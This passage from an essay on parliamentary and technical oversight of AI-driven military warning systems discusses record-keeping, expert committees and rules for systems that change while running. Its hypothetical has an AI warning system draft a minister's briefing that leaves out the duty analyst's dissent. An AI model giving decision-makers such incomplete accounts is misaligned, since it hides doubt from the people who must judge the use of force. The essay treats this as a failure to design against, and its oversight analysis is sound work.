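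Closed sessions answer much of the objection about secrecy, but the objection is stronger for the record itself, because a file listing everything a warning system overlooked would be very valuable to a spy. Governments could divide the record so that a committee sees who disagreed and what the software cut, while only a few inspectors see the technical weaknesses.

A committee could also receive all this and not understand it. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and most members have no technical staff of their own with access to secrets. Other countries have built expertise into oversight. Since 2018, Dutch intelligence agencies have needed approval from a three-member committee that includes a technical expert before using many intrusive surveillance powers. That committee doesn't deal with war, but it shows that an outside body with technical knowledge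 can have real power to refuse. Knowledge alone won't be enough. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that incentives, automation bias and political resistance to accountability undermine the human oversight that exists on paper, and that the main failure in military AI is therefore not technological.

The hardest problem, which Patel raised, is that notification rules don't suit systems that run continuously. Such a system's effect on decisions may change without anyone authorising anything new. Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2026) discusses the same difficulty for company boards. A board has to reconsider whether its approval of an AI system is still meaningful whenever the conditions behind that approval may have changed. The model's name, training data and audit report mostly describe the system the company bought, not the one now operating.

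For a warning system, those conditions might include a new version of the model, a new data source, a different alarm level or a sudden rise in alarms. Each could trigger a new test and a notice to the committee, as a significant change to a covert action already does. The committee needs to hear about only the few outputs, out of millions, that officials relied on when they decided to use force.

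### The invented strike again

Suppose the ministry that mistook an exercise for an invasion had adopted the strongest of these measures together. Before the system enters service, the head of an oversight body must sign a statement that it is fit for its purpose. She asks how it performs on large exercises and learns that nobody has tested this. She approves it only for putting troops on alert, not as a ground for using force. The minister, worried about the neighbour, overrules her in writing, and a copy goes to a parliamentary committee.

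Months later the system flags the troop movement but withholds its alarm from the duty analyst until he has filed his own assessment. He reviews the neighbour's announcements and a set of images that includes some the system passed over, and writes that the movement is probably an exercise. The system then drafts the briefing note and, as before, leaves out his view.

The record would preserve the deleted paragraph, but a minister in a crisis is unlikely to compare drafts. The committee would receive the record within 72 hours, by which time the soldiers might already be dead, and the pause and audit would come even later. Knowing that the committee would read everything might make the minister more careful, but it would not alert them to the doubt in the deleted paragraph.

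A rule that sends the analyst's assessment directly to the minister would expose the dissent in time. The assessment would appear next to the machine's note, in the analyst's own words, and neither the software nor any official in between could edit it. The minister would then see one source reporting an invasion and another reporting an exercise. If the two were equally reliable and independent, the chance of an invasion would be about 5%, and the minister would have a strong case for telephoning the neighbour's defence minister before doing anything else.
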